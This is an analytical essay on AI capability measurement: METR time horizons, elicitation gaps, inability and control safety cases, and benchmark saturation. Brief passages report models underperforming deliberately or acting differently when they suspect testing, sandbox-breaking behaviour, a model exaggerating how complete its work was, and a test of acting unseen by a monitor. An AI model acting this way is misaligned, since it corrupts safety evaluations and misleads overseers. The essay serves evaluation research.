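METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

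Timing people on such long tasks would take a lot of work. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so a single 100-hour task would need 400 hours, compared with about 2,500 hours for all the timings in the original study. If half the attempts failed, as they did on the longer tasks in that study, only two would count. Estimating the times takes much less work, but any error the estimates share carries over to the horizon. If the estimates for all the long tasks are double the true times, a model whose limit lies among those tasks will appear to have twice its true horizon.

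The update also tested work that depends on judgment, and models did worse on it than on coding. In one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America links the difference to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This training works best where a program can check success, as in mathematics and coding.

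Human time is a useful scale of difficulty only where a model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer, and this varies between fields. If a model never succeeds at a kind of work, however short the task, testers can't estimate a time horizon for it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite an earlier METR analysis in which human time was only weakly related to success at understanding videos. They also cite a study that found human time a poor predictor of success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

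### Does a doubling always mean the same thing?

Soon after METR introduced the scale, the psychologist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the use of human time to measure their difficulty a flawed premise. A task can take a long time because it is laborious, even if no part of it is hard. METR tries to exclude such cases by using coherent tasks that can't easily be split up. It would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

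Nguyen and Fithian tested the premise on METR's data, which cover 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. METR's formula assumes difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time, t. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂(t) with a flexible curve, f(log₂(t)), that can change slope but never decrease. In their main version, they also estimated a separate difficulty for each task and allowed similar tasks to have related difficulties.

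Human time predicted difficulty well overall, but not between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for the models, even though the longest took people 15 times as long as the shortest. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty was close to METR's straight line.

The same increase in a horizon can therefore represent very different improvements. Suppose difficulty rises by 0.1 logits per doubling inside the flat range and by 0.6 above it. An improvement of 0.29 logits would lift one model's horizon from 4 minutes to 30, but another's only from 60 minutes to about 84. On METR's chart, the first model would appear to have made much more progress.

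To check that the bend wasn't due to overfitting, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the 79 task families and predicted the results on them from the rest. Their curves scored better on average than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, is in this range, but the leading models of 2026 are far above it.

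The reanalysis also gives some support to the overall shape of METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's rescaled estimates of the models' abilities nearly matched METR's original horizons, and matched them more closely than their own revised horizons did. This is possible because an ability estimate uses a model's results on every task, and most tasks fit the straight line well enough. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are inaccurate.

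The relationship may not stay straight for much longer tasks. The suite that Nguyen and Fithian studied stops at about 30 hours, and the curve could become flat or steep again beyond that. If it were flat between 30 and 100 hours, a small improvement would look like a sudden leap. Detecting a flat stretch would require many tasks in that range, with human times accurate enough to reveal it.

Even if the line were perfectly straight, doublings of the horizon would be equal only in logits, meaning that each one would multiply a model's odds of success on a given task by the same factor. Whether the step from one hour to two matters as much to an employer, or for safety, as the step from eight to 16 depends on what people do with the model.

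### Which results depend on the analysis?

Kwa and colleagues estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, but the estimate for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. A horizon grows about tenfold in a year at 109 days per doubling, and about 17-fold at 89 days. Changing the tasks therefore greatly affected the estimate of the recent trend, although both versions show rapid exponential growth.

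*WeirdML Time Horizons*, which analyzed a different set of tasks, found that time horizons doubled about every five months. It used language models to estimate how long people would take, so it is only rough support, but it does show that the exponential pattern isn't unique to METR's tasks.

The past trend is much clearer than the future one. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post that reanalyses the data with item response theory, fits four models of progress. Their estimates of the past are similar and they fit the data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. For example, a horizon of 16 hours that doubles every four months would reach 128 hours after a year. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach about 170 hours, a difference that METR's intervals couldn't reveal. After three years,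 the first horizon would have doubled nine times and the second about 22 times.

The horizons of individual models are less certain than the trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, and the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimated, with great uncertainty, that errors in the human times inflate the horizons of the leading models by around 30%.

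Such errors don't simply cancel out. Some tasks are among the longest because their recorded times are too high, so the long tasks as a group are easier than their recorded times suggest. Suppose the average task takes 30 minutes and, measured in doublings, true times are on average 10% closer to 30 minutes than recorded times are. A model with a true horizon of eight hours is four doublings above the average, but the fit would place it 4/0.9 = 4.4 doublings above, at almost 11 hours. The same errors would cause almost no bias for a model with a horizon near 30 minutes.

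### Whose hours?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic and that its human testers are a small, biased sample drawn from its staff's peers. METR's researchers had themselves listed many of the ways the tasks differ from real work: a program scores every task, models don't have to deal with other people or agents, and few tasks involve a limited resource or penalize a single mistake.

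How long a task takes depends heavily on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues timed work on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. At those ratios, a four-hour horizon in contractor time would be 13 to 48 minutes in maintainer time. METR acknowledges this limit and compares its testers to new employees or freelancers, who start out knowing little about a project.

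To check how realistic their longer tasks were, Kwa and colleagues rated them on 16 features of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Among tasks that take humans equally long, models did worse on the messier ones, but their results improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. This supports the estimated rate of progress more than the estimated length of task that models can complete, and even the messiest METR task may be much cleaner than most office work.

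METR also replies that horizons grow exponentially in other domains, though their lengths differ widely. In a response on Transformer, an online publication about AI, Witkin says the benchmarks for those domains have the same faults: many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on them. If he is right, agreement between the benchmarks is weaker evidence for the trend than it appears, because the same errors could affect them all.

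Results from inside AI companies avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded less often on longer tasks, as METR's method assumes. A line through the two October figures would cross 50% at a task length of a little over two hours.

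That is about a seventh of Claude Mythos Preview's 16 hours. The gap between contractors and maintainers is large enough to explain this difference if OpenAI's time estimates are for researchers who already know the code. But OpenAI's agents in October were probably stronger than a model from the spring, so the true difference is likely to be more than sevenfold.

Success depended even more on the kind of work than on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Differences in length may explain some of this 54-point range, but the drop between the two lengths of task was only 11 points. A single time horizon for AI research would hide this variation.

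In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds a larger gap at 80% reliability. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he calculates that internal tasks at that level take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His corresponding benchmark horizons are 41 and 33 times as long, but he converted them from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than measuring the same models on METR's tasks. If contractors take 18 times as long as insiders, that alone would reduce the gap at OpenAI from a factor of 33 to about two. If they take five times as long, a factor of more than six would remain.

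### Is 50% too low a bar?

After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, some commentators said the model had "broken" the chart. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% or 95%. He also considers reliability the main problem with generative AI, and a 50% horizon doesn't measure it.

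He is right about the room for improvement. Naam's version of METR's chart gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about four hours, far below the longest tasks. A 50% horizon is still a reasonable way to mark the middle of the success curve, but it isn't the length of task that a user can safely hand over.

Much higher levels of reliability are hard to measure with these tasks. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks. In the table above, a model with a four-hour horizon reaches 99% only on tasks of about 70 seconds or less. Also, if even 2% of the short tasks were faulty and impossible to solve, no model could reach 99% at any length. METR expects the true horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%, but that is an extrapolation.

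The 80% figures are less reliable than they appear. METR's curve has only two parameters, which set its position and slope, so improvement on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits.

Suppose a model passes 75% of 30-minute tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. A curve through these two points gives a 50% horizon of 1.7 hours and an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. A newer model also passes 75% of the 30-minute tasks, but it passes 40% of the eight-hour ones. Its 50% horizon is 3.8 hours, but its 80% horizon is 18 minutes. The newer model does as well on the short tasks and better on the long ones, and its 80% horizon is lower only because its curve is flatter.

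Claude Opus 4.5 may be a real example of a flatter curve. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The ratio between the two horizons implies a slope of about 0.4, flatter than the 0.6 used above. The model may have been unreliable on short tasks, or its success on long ones may have flattened the curve.

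The forum post on trajectories goes further, and its full title calls the 80% horizons "an order of magnitude off". The horizon for typical tasks can differ greatly from the horizon for tasks drawn at random, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model with a four-hour horizon has an 82% chance of passing a two-hour task of typical difficulty. Some two-hour tasks are much harder and others much easier, so its average pass rate over all of them could be only 65%. Its 80% horizon would then be about two hours for typical tasks but 48 minutes for tasks drawn at random. The second figure is more useful to someone who knows only how long a task would take a person.

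METR suggests a more flexible curve as one solution. Nguyen and Fithian also recommend plotting each model's chance of success at fixed human times, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. To measure success on 30-minute tasks directly, an evaluator can run the model on many different tasks of about that length and report the share of runs that succeed. That share doesn't depend on how the model did on eight-hour tasks.

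## When does failure on a test show that a model lacks a capability?

A measured success rate depends on how the testers ran the model. This matters most in safety testing, where a company may release a model with light safeguards because the model failed tests of dangerous abilities. That decision is sound only if the model would also fail with the best set-up users could give it.

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, or it may come from a confusing prompt, a missing tool, a tight budget or a refusal to try. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) applies this to dangerous capabilities, which developers can easily demonstrate when a model has them but can't easily rule out.

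Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model can do a task. If it can, each run has a 30% chance of success, and if it can't, every run fails. One success shows that the model can do the task. One failure lowers the probability that it can to 41%, and ten failures in a row lower it to about 3%. If there is also a 20% chance that the set-up lacks something even a capable model would need, ten failures lower the probability only to 18%, and more runs cannot bring it below about 17% unless the evaluator improves the set-up.

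### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Clymer and colleagues adapted it to advanced AI. One of their arguments, the inability argument, is that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if someone removed every restriction on it. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers were then relying mainly on inability arguments.

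Testers can't safely let a model attempt a real attack, so they give it proxy tasks, which are safer and usually easier. Clymer and colleagues consider, for example, the danger that a model could copy itself across the internet and earn money to keep itself running. Their example of a proxy task is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, without human help.

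| Premise | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| Testers have listed the ways a model or its users could cause the harm | The list leaves out a workable plan |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't carry out those plans | The plan can succeed by a route that avoids the proxy task |
| The model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them | It succeeds rarely, and the testers ran it too few times |
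| The extra training reliably brings out hidden ability | The training examples were too few, or showed a method that doesn't suit the model |
| The model will remain unable while it is in use | It learns from experience, or someone trains it further |
| The testers are about as good at finding plans as real attackers or the model itself | Outsiders have more time, or invent better tools after release |

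A test score can directly establish only one of the premises, that the model fails the proxy tasks. The others need separate evidence, and Clymer and colleagues say researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when extra training brings out a hidden ability.

The kind of training matters too. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from human demonstrations of the task. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the model lacks the capability, because this method can only strengthen successes that the model already produces. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, 100 training attempts have a 90% chance of containing no success to reward.

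*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) builds a similar argument about cyberattacks. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and connects each to a risk, a proxy task, a test setting and a result, so readers can see which step lacks evidence.

### Why an easy failed task is valuable

If a model can't do an easy task, it should be even less able to do a hard one of the same kind. Clymer and colleagues suggest using easier versions of a dangerous activity to measure how far a model is from being able to do it, a distance they call the margin of safety.

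If a model fails a proxy task 40 times out of 40, we can say with 95% confidence that its pass rate on that task is below about 7%. The limit is lower for a dangerous activity that is harder than the proxy task. The table shows how much lower it is under the Rasch model, for several differences in difficulty.

| Extra difficulty (logits) | Highest likely pass rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
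|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7% | above 99% |
| 1 | 2.8% | 94% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 65% |
| 4 | 0.14% | 13% |
| 6 | 0.02% | 2% |

The same 40 failures support a much stronger conclusion when the failed task is easier, so the easiest failed item is the most useful evidence that a model lacks a capability. As models improve, they start to pass the easy proxy tasks, and evaluators have to rely on failures at tasks closer to the dangerous capability itself.

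The table assumes that both tasks depend on the same ability. If the dangerous activity needs a different skill from the one the proxy task tests, and the model is three logits stronger in that skill, a margin of four logits shrinks to one. For example, leading models' mistakes about the colours of letters on a neon sign are not evidence of a limit on what they can do in mathematics.

Failing a proxy task shows that a model can't carry out a dangerous activity only if the task is both easier than the activity and a necessary part of it. The second condition is hard to guarantee. For example, a model might fail to open a Mechanical Turk account because it can't read a visual puzzle on the sign-up page, but still be able to earn money by selling software.

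### How far the set-up changes the score

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's test score and what it could achieve with better prompts, tools or training, or more computing power. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites an observation by the evaluation group Apollo Research that models that fail a task often succeed when given better tools. It also cites a 2024 METR finding that, on some agentic tasks, changes in elicitation affected results much more than changes in model version.

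Artvoice's *Fable 5 Is Anthropic's Most Capable AI Model Ever Released* reports that earlier Claude models could play Pokémon FireRed only with software that supplied maps and navigation aids. Claude Fable 5 finished the game from screenshots alone. A tester who had given the earlier models only screenshots would have concluded that they couldn't play the game.

The gap varies widely. Allowing 32 attempts instead of one raised GPT-5's score on the original FrontierMath from 29% to 46%. More reasoning can also lower a score. LinuxArena tests whether a model can act without a monitor noticing. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the model succeeded on it 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. A tester who used only extended reasoning, assuming it was the strongest setting, would have underestimated the model.

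The other comparison shows a small effect. After Anthropic updated a virology test to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Their ranking reversed, though Anthropic doesn't consider the differences meaningful.

Each of these figures comes from changing one part of a test, so none measures the whole gap between a routine test and the best performance a determined user could get by combining better prompts, tools and fine-tuning. To show that a model lacks a capability, evaluators need a margin of safety larger than that gap. In the table above, an elicitation gap of two logits would cut the margin from four logits to two and raise the highest likely pass rate from 0.14% to 1%.

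Refusals can also make a model score below its actual capability. Mythos 5.1 refused parts of some biology tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier version without the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Even that version sometimes refused or underperformed. Anthropic also suspects that some of the model's scientific weaknesses are more pronounced in the earlier version than in the released one, so the earlier version's scores may underestimate what the released model can do even on tasks it didn't refuse.

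Models can also underperform deliberately, so a low score does not necessarily show that a model lacks a capability. A model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the two Claude 5.2 models said they suspected this more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

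### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy set a capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which a model would reach if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use them.

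Anthropic explained at the time that the policy's stricter standard applied to models that reached the threshold and to models it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below it. The policy required evidence that a model lacked the capability, so a model could need the safeguards even if no test showed that it was dangerous.

Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold, although its results on proxy tasks were improving. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude Opus 4 did clearly better on some of these tasks. Some outside testers also said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less and, in Anthropic's judgment, didn't approach the threshold.

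These results weakened the inability argument for Opus 4 but didn't prove that the model had the capability. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said the company didn't claim to know that the model was risky, but the model was close enough that "we can't rule it out". Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of safeguards, and it said it might relax the new ones if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

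A simple calculation shows why it can make sense to act on a doubt. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, C the cost of the safeguards, and L the harm they would prevent if it does. The safeguards are worth having when

p × L > C

If L is 100 times C, they are worthwhile whenever p is above 1%. To justify leaving them out, an evaluator has to show that the ability is very unlikely, not merely less likely than not.

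### What replaces a test that models pass?

Anthropic soon faced the same difficulty with automated AI research. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had saturated most of the tests that Anthropic used to rule out dangerous autonomy. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

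The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who believed the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who believed it was 1%. Five of the 16 employees at first chose a higher answer. After Anthropic followed up with them, 15 employees were on record as answering below 50%, and one had never answered the question directly. METR judged the survey and the rest of Anthropic's published evidence inadequate. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

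By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, recent models had passed the highest human scores on many of the automated AI research tests, and Anthropic stopped running them. Its main evidence that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace its researchers was their daily experience with the model. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to check important claims.

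Anthropic also built a harder test, CoBench, from real problems that its engineers had solved. The model receives the code, logs and internal messages as they stood at a past date and has to find the cause of a fault. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored less. Because the pass mark was stated in advance, the argument that the model lacks this capability is easier to check than a general impression, but the choice of 85% is still a judgment. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped investigating too early, but doubts that this affected the score much.

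In METR's own tests, Mythos 5.1 was particularly strong at speeding up the training of a small language model, where it could measure its progress continuously, but it was below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks. That conclusion holds only if such projects need good judgment from the model itself. In its review of the Opus 4.6 evidence, METR had warned that AI could greatly accelerate research even if people still chose the direction.

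Anthropic no longer tries to rule out that a model has reached the lower of its two current biology thresholds, which covers help with known weapons. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. The company assumes that the model may have the ability and relies on safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, Anthropic has replaced an inability argument with a control argument, which is that the model can't cause a catastrophe while the safeguards work.

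A model crosses the higher threshold if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 was below this threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same decision for Mythos 5.1, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment and errors that only specialists would catch. Experts observed these failures while working with the model, so a user who found a better way to work with it could weaken the case that it is below the threshold. Despite its decision, Anthropic applied some of the stricter safeguards.

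In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the next system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the biology decision but asks what score would have changed it. He rejects Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was below the AI research threshold, a threshold that includes a doubling of the pace of progress. The estimated acceleration was 1.88-fold, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and 32 of 100 repeated fits gave at least 2, so the estimate can't rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on the progress it expected from future models.

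### Does a benchmark's value to governance lie in its hardest items?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that as models improve, a benchmark's usefulness to regulators becomes concentrated in its few hardest items. They give each item a discriminating power of

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty and c is the capability of the leading models. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. The exposure z runs from 0 to 1 and rises if developers have trained on the item or tuned their models to it. A benchmark's validity, B, is the sum of these values, with each item weighted by its importance to governance. The variance of a score's random error is proportional to 1/B², so halving B quadruples the variance.

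This argument is about items near the leading models' limits, which are not always the ones no model has solved. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that an item so far beyond every model that they all fail it doesn't separate them either.

To test how concentrated the value becomes, we can use the Rasch information formula, p(1 − p), in place of φ. The table shows each group's share of the information in a benchmark with 90 easy items, five at the leading models' ability level and five that are five logits above it, assuming equal weights and no exposure.

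| Items | Share if the easy items are 4 logits below the models | Share if they are 6 logits below |
|---|---|---|
| 90 easy items | 55% | 15% |
| 5 items at the models' ability | 44% | 83% |
| 5 much harder items | 1% | 2% |

Esposito and Zhang are right about the direction of the change, but a large number of easy items can remain useful for some time. Items that no model solves contribute almost nothing in either case.

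Their formula is less suitable for safety decisions, because it gives an item credit only for separating the leading models from one another, while a regulator may need to know whether any of them can do something dangerous. Suppose a test has 20 tasks that a model would have to complete to carry out an attack, and every leading model fails all of them under strong elicitation. The test can't rank the models, so the formula gives it little value, but the failures support the argument that none of the models can carry out the attack. Giving the tasks more weight doesn't solve the problem, because the formula multiplies the weight by a discriminating power close to zero. For this purpose, the most useful difficulty depends on the dangerous activity and doesn't rise as models improve.

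Esposito and Zhang studied the cost of hard items using pay data for more than 1,000 professionals who do AI training and evaluation work through the company micro1. People working on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium over their main jobs that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. This supports the claim that expert evaluation work is scarce, but it doesn't show how much information the resulting items provide. Esposito and Zhang list how item difficulties change over time as an open question.

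They recommend keeping live test items secret while making the procedures public. Companies that rely on benchmarks to show compliance would have to disclose the spread of difficulty, the checks for contamination, the evaluators' credentials and the date of the last major update. To assess a claim that a model can't do something, regulators would also need to know which prompts, tools, budgets and fine-tuning the testers tried before recording a failure.

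## What can be measured once a model solves every task?

To locate the limit of a model's abilities, evaluators need tasks that the model fails, and many benchmarks are running out of them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and found high saturation in 29 of them. Their measure compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth-best model's, s₅. It divides the gap by SE, the standard error of the difference, and converts the result to an index from 0 to 1:

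saturation index = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

If the top five models tie, the index is 1. Saturation counts as high when the index is at least 0.7, which means the gap is smaller than about 0.6 standard errors.

The figure of nearly half is rough, because the index depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They treat a test's effective size as the square root of its number of items, so that a few huge benchmarks don't distort the comparison. A test with 400 items therefore counts as having 20. If the best model scores 95% on it and the fifth-best scores 90%, its index is just under 0.7, but counting all 400 items would bring the index below 0.001. When they tried the full sizes, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

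The index also doesn't measure how high the scores are. If five models all scored around 40%, the index would be high even though each model failed most of the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say it is often hard to distinguish from saturation in practice. Some of the 29 benchmarks may therefore still have many tasks that every model fails.

Saturation was more common among benchmarks over five years old (55%) than among those from the past two years (43%), but the trend wasn't statistically significant. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Larger tests were less saturated, but this partly follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

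When a model solves every item, its score gives only a lower limit on its ability. If it solves n items of equal difficulty, we can say with 95% confidence that its pass rate at that difficulty is above 0.05^(1/n). For 40 items this is 93%, which under the Rasch model puts the AI's ability at least 2.6 logits above the items' difficulty. For 400 items, its ability is at least 4.9 logits above. Solving more items of the same difficulty raises the lower limit, but we can't set an upper limit until the model fails an item.

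### Changing the kind of task

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that the usual design for a reasoning benchmark was obsolete. Such a benchmark is text only, easy to grade, short enough for an expert to finish in several hours, and limited to tasks on which human experts beat AI. Epoch AI recommended giving up at least one of these features, although the resulting tests take more time and money to build.

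The easiest change is to stop limiting tasks to text. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models which step of the manual first used each part. Top models got about 40% right, though people seem able to finish the task in well under half an hour.

Longer tasks can also restore some difficulty, though perhaps only briefly. In GraphWalks, a model has to trace a very long list of connections. Claude Mythos scored 80% on it, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Epoch AI sees more room for improvement in long runs of card games and in very large software projects. METR's longer tasks apply the same idea.

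Work that is hard to grade needs expert judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for the contestants. Google DeepMind's system reached gold-medal standard, as djbinder notes in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). Epoch AI suggests entering AI work in other settings where people already judge each other's work, such as short-story contests and best-paper awards. But each entry would produce only one result, so it would take many to estimate a pass rate.

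The last option is to set tasks on which scores can exceed human level. PostTrainBench tests how well AI systems can improve a language model through further training. The human baseline is 51.1%, and a system that reaches it can still score higher.

Some of these changes are better than others at finding the limit that the old test missed. A score of 40% on the furniture task shows a weakness in reading images, but it doesn't show how much harder text problems could get before the same model failed. Longer problems, or problems that human experts can't solve, can test the original skill at higher levels of difficulty.

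### Problems that no person has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a set of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve. There are no known answers to compare against, so each problem needs its own checking program, called a verifier.

One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, but a program can check a proposed answer by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, some other verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of full proof. For example, an AI system might demonstrate a new method by factoring very large numbers faster than any known method.

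Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which logs corrections and solutions, reports that the benchmark grew to 50 problems in July 2026. In August, Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after a report that credited three people and Claude. That month it also credited humans with solving a problem on the Mathieu group M23, because they said they couldn't clearly separate their reasoning from the AI's. In September, it introduced the label "human + AI" for solutions in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous, and applied the label to several problems.

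Epoch AI has also removed problems from the list. The first problem that AI solved was a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian and a colleague had published in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had rated it "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to be publishable. Epoch AI later removed the conjecture because it judged it not notable enough. It also removed two problems whose verifiers could have missed correct solutions.

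A failure on one of the remaining problems may not reflect the model's ability, because the problem may have no answer in the form the verifier requires. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom cite an estimate that 10–40% of the open problems are unsolvable in that form, so even a perfect solver might score only 60%.

### Pass rates on open problems

Adamczewski and Bloom avoid this difficulty by asking for formal proofs. They chose 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were open in August 2026. A model must either prove or disprove each one, so a task can be solved even if its conjecture is false. The model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

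Five models had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, and the other four models resolved none. Those four zeros are a floor effect, so they can't be used to rank those four models against each other.

Further attempts by GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, showed roughly where its limits lie. It resolved one conjecture in all six attempts, another in all four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. The first two seem to be well within its abilities, and the other three closer to its limits. The conjecture it resolved in half its attempts dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem".

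The evidence about the other conjectures is weaker. GPT-6 Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of them, about three per conjecture, and all failed. Three failures on one conjecture are compatible with a pass rate of up to 63%, but the 172 failures suggest that the average pass rate is below about 2%. The model may also have found a correct argument that it couldn't express in Lean because Lean's mathematical library lacks some standard results.

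### Counting solved problems

In December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. People and AI systems both contributed to these results. For instance, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, resolved the Riemann hypothesis working with internal Claude models.

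This count has a fixed denominator, which a collection of announcements lacks, so it is good evidence that the limit of what people and AI can do together has moved a long way. But it doesn't show where the limit is now, because nobody has published which models tried which problems, how often, or with how much computing power. Solving 32 problems is a 32% success rate if AI systems seriously attempted all 100, but an 80% success rate if they attempted only 40, in which case many of the remaining 68 may be within their reach.

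The ranking also measures how much mathematicians discuss a problem, which is a poor guide to how hard it is for a model. A famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Epoch AI similarly says of its own open problems that only analysis of a solution can show whether it needed new theory. The list therefore can't show which solved problem was the hardest or which failed one was the easiest.

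OpenAI has data that would help locate a model's limits. In October 2026, it released a model's solutions to 372 of about 4,000 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% covered special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the 4,000. But OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). A list of those failures, with the number of attempts and the computing budget for each, would be much more useful than another list of successes.

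The same release shows the limits of testing only for objects that a program can check. Of its 372 results, 21% were counterexamples. Most were proofs of general statements, which a benchmark like Open Problems largely has to leave out.

Counts from open-ended projects are even harder to interpret. The website Left to Solve, which lets volunteers' AI agents work on tens of thousands of problems, reported 2,616 solutions within days of its launch in November 2026. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* reports that many of these solutions were to problems from an online encyclopedia of number sequences rather than to famous problems. Some were valid proofs of wrongly stated problems.

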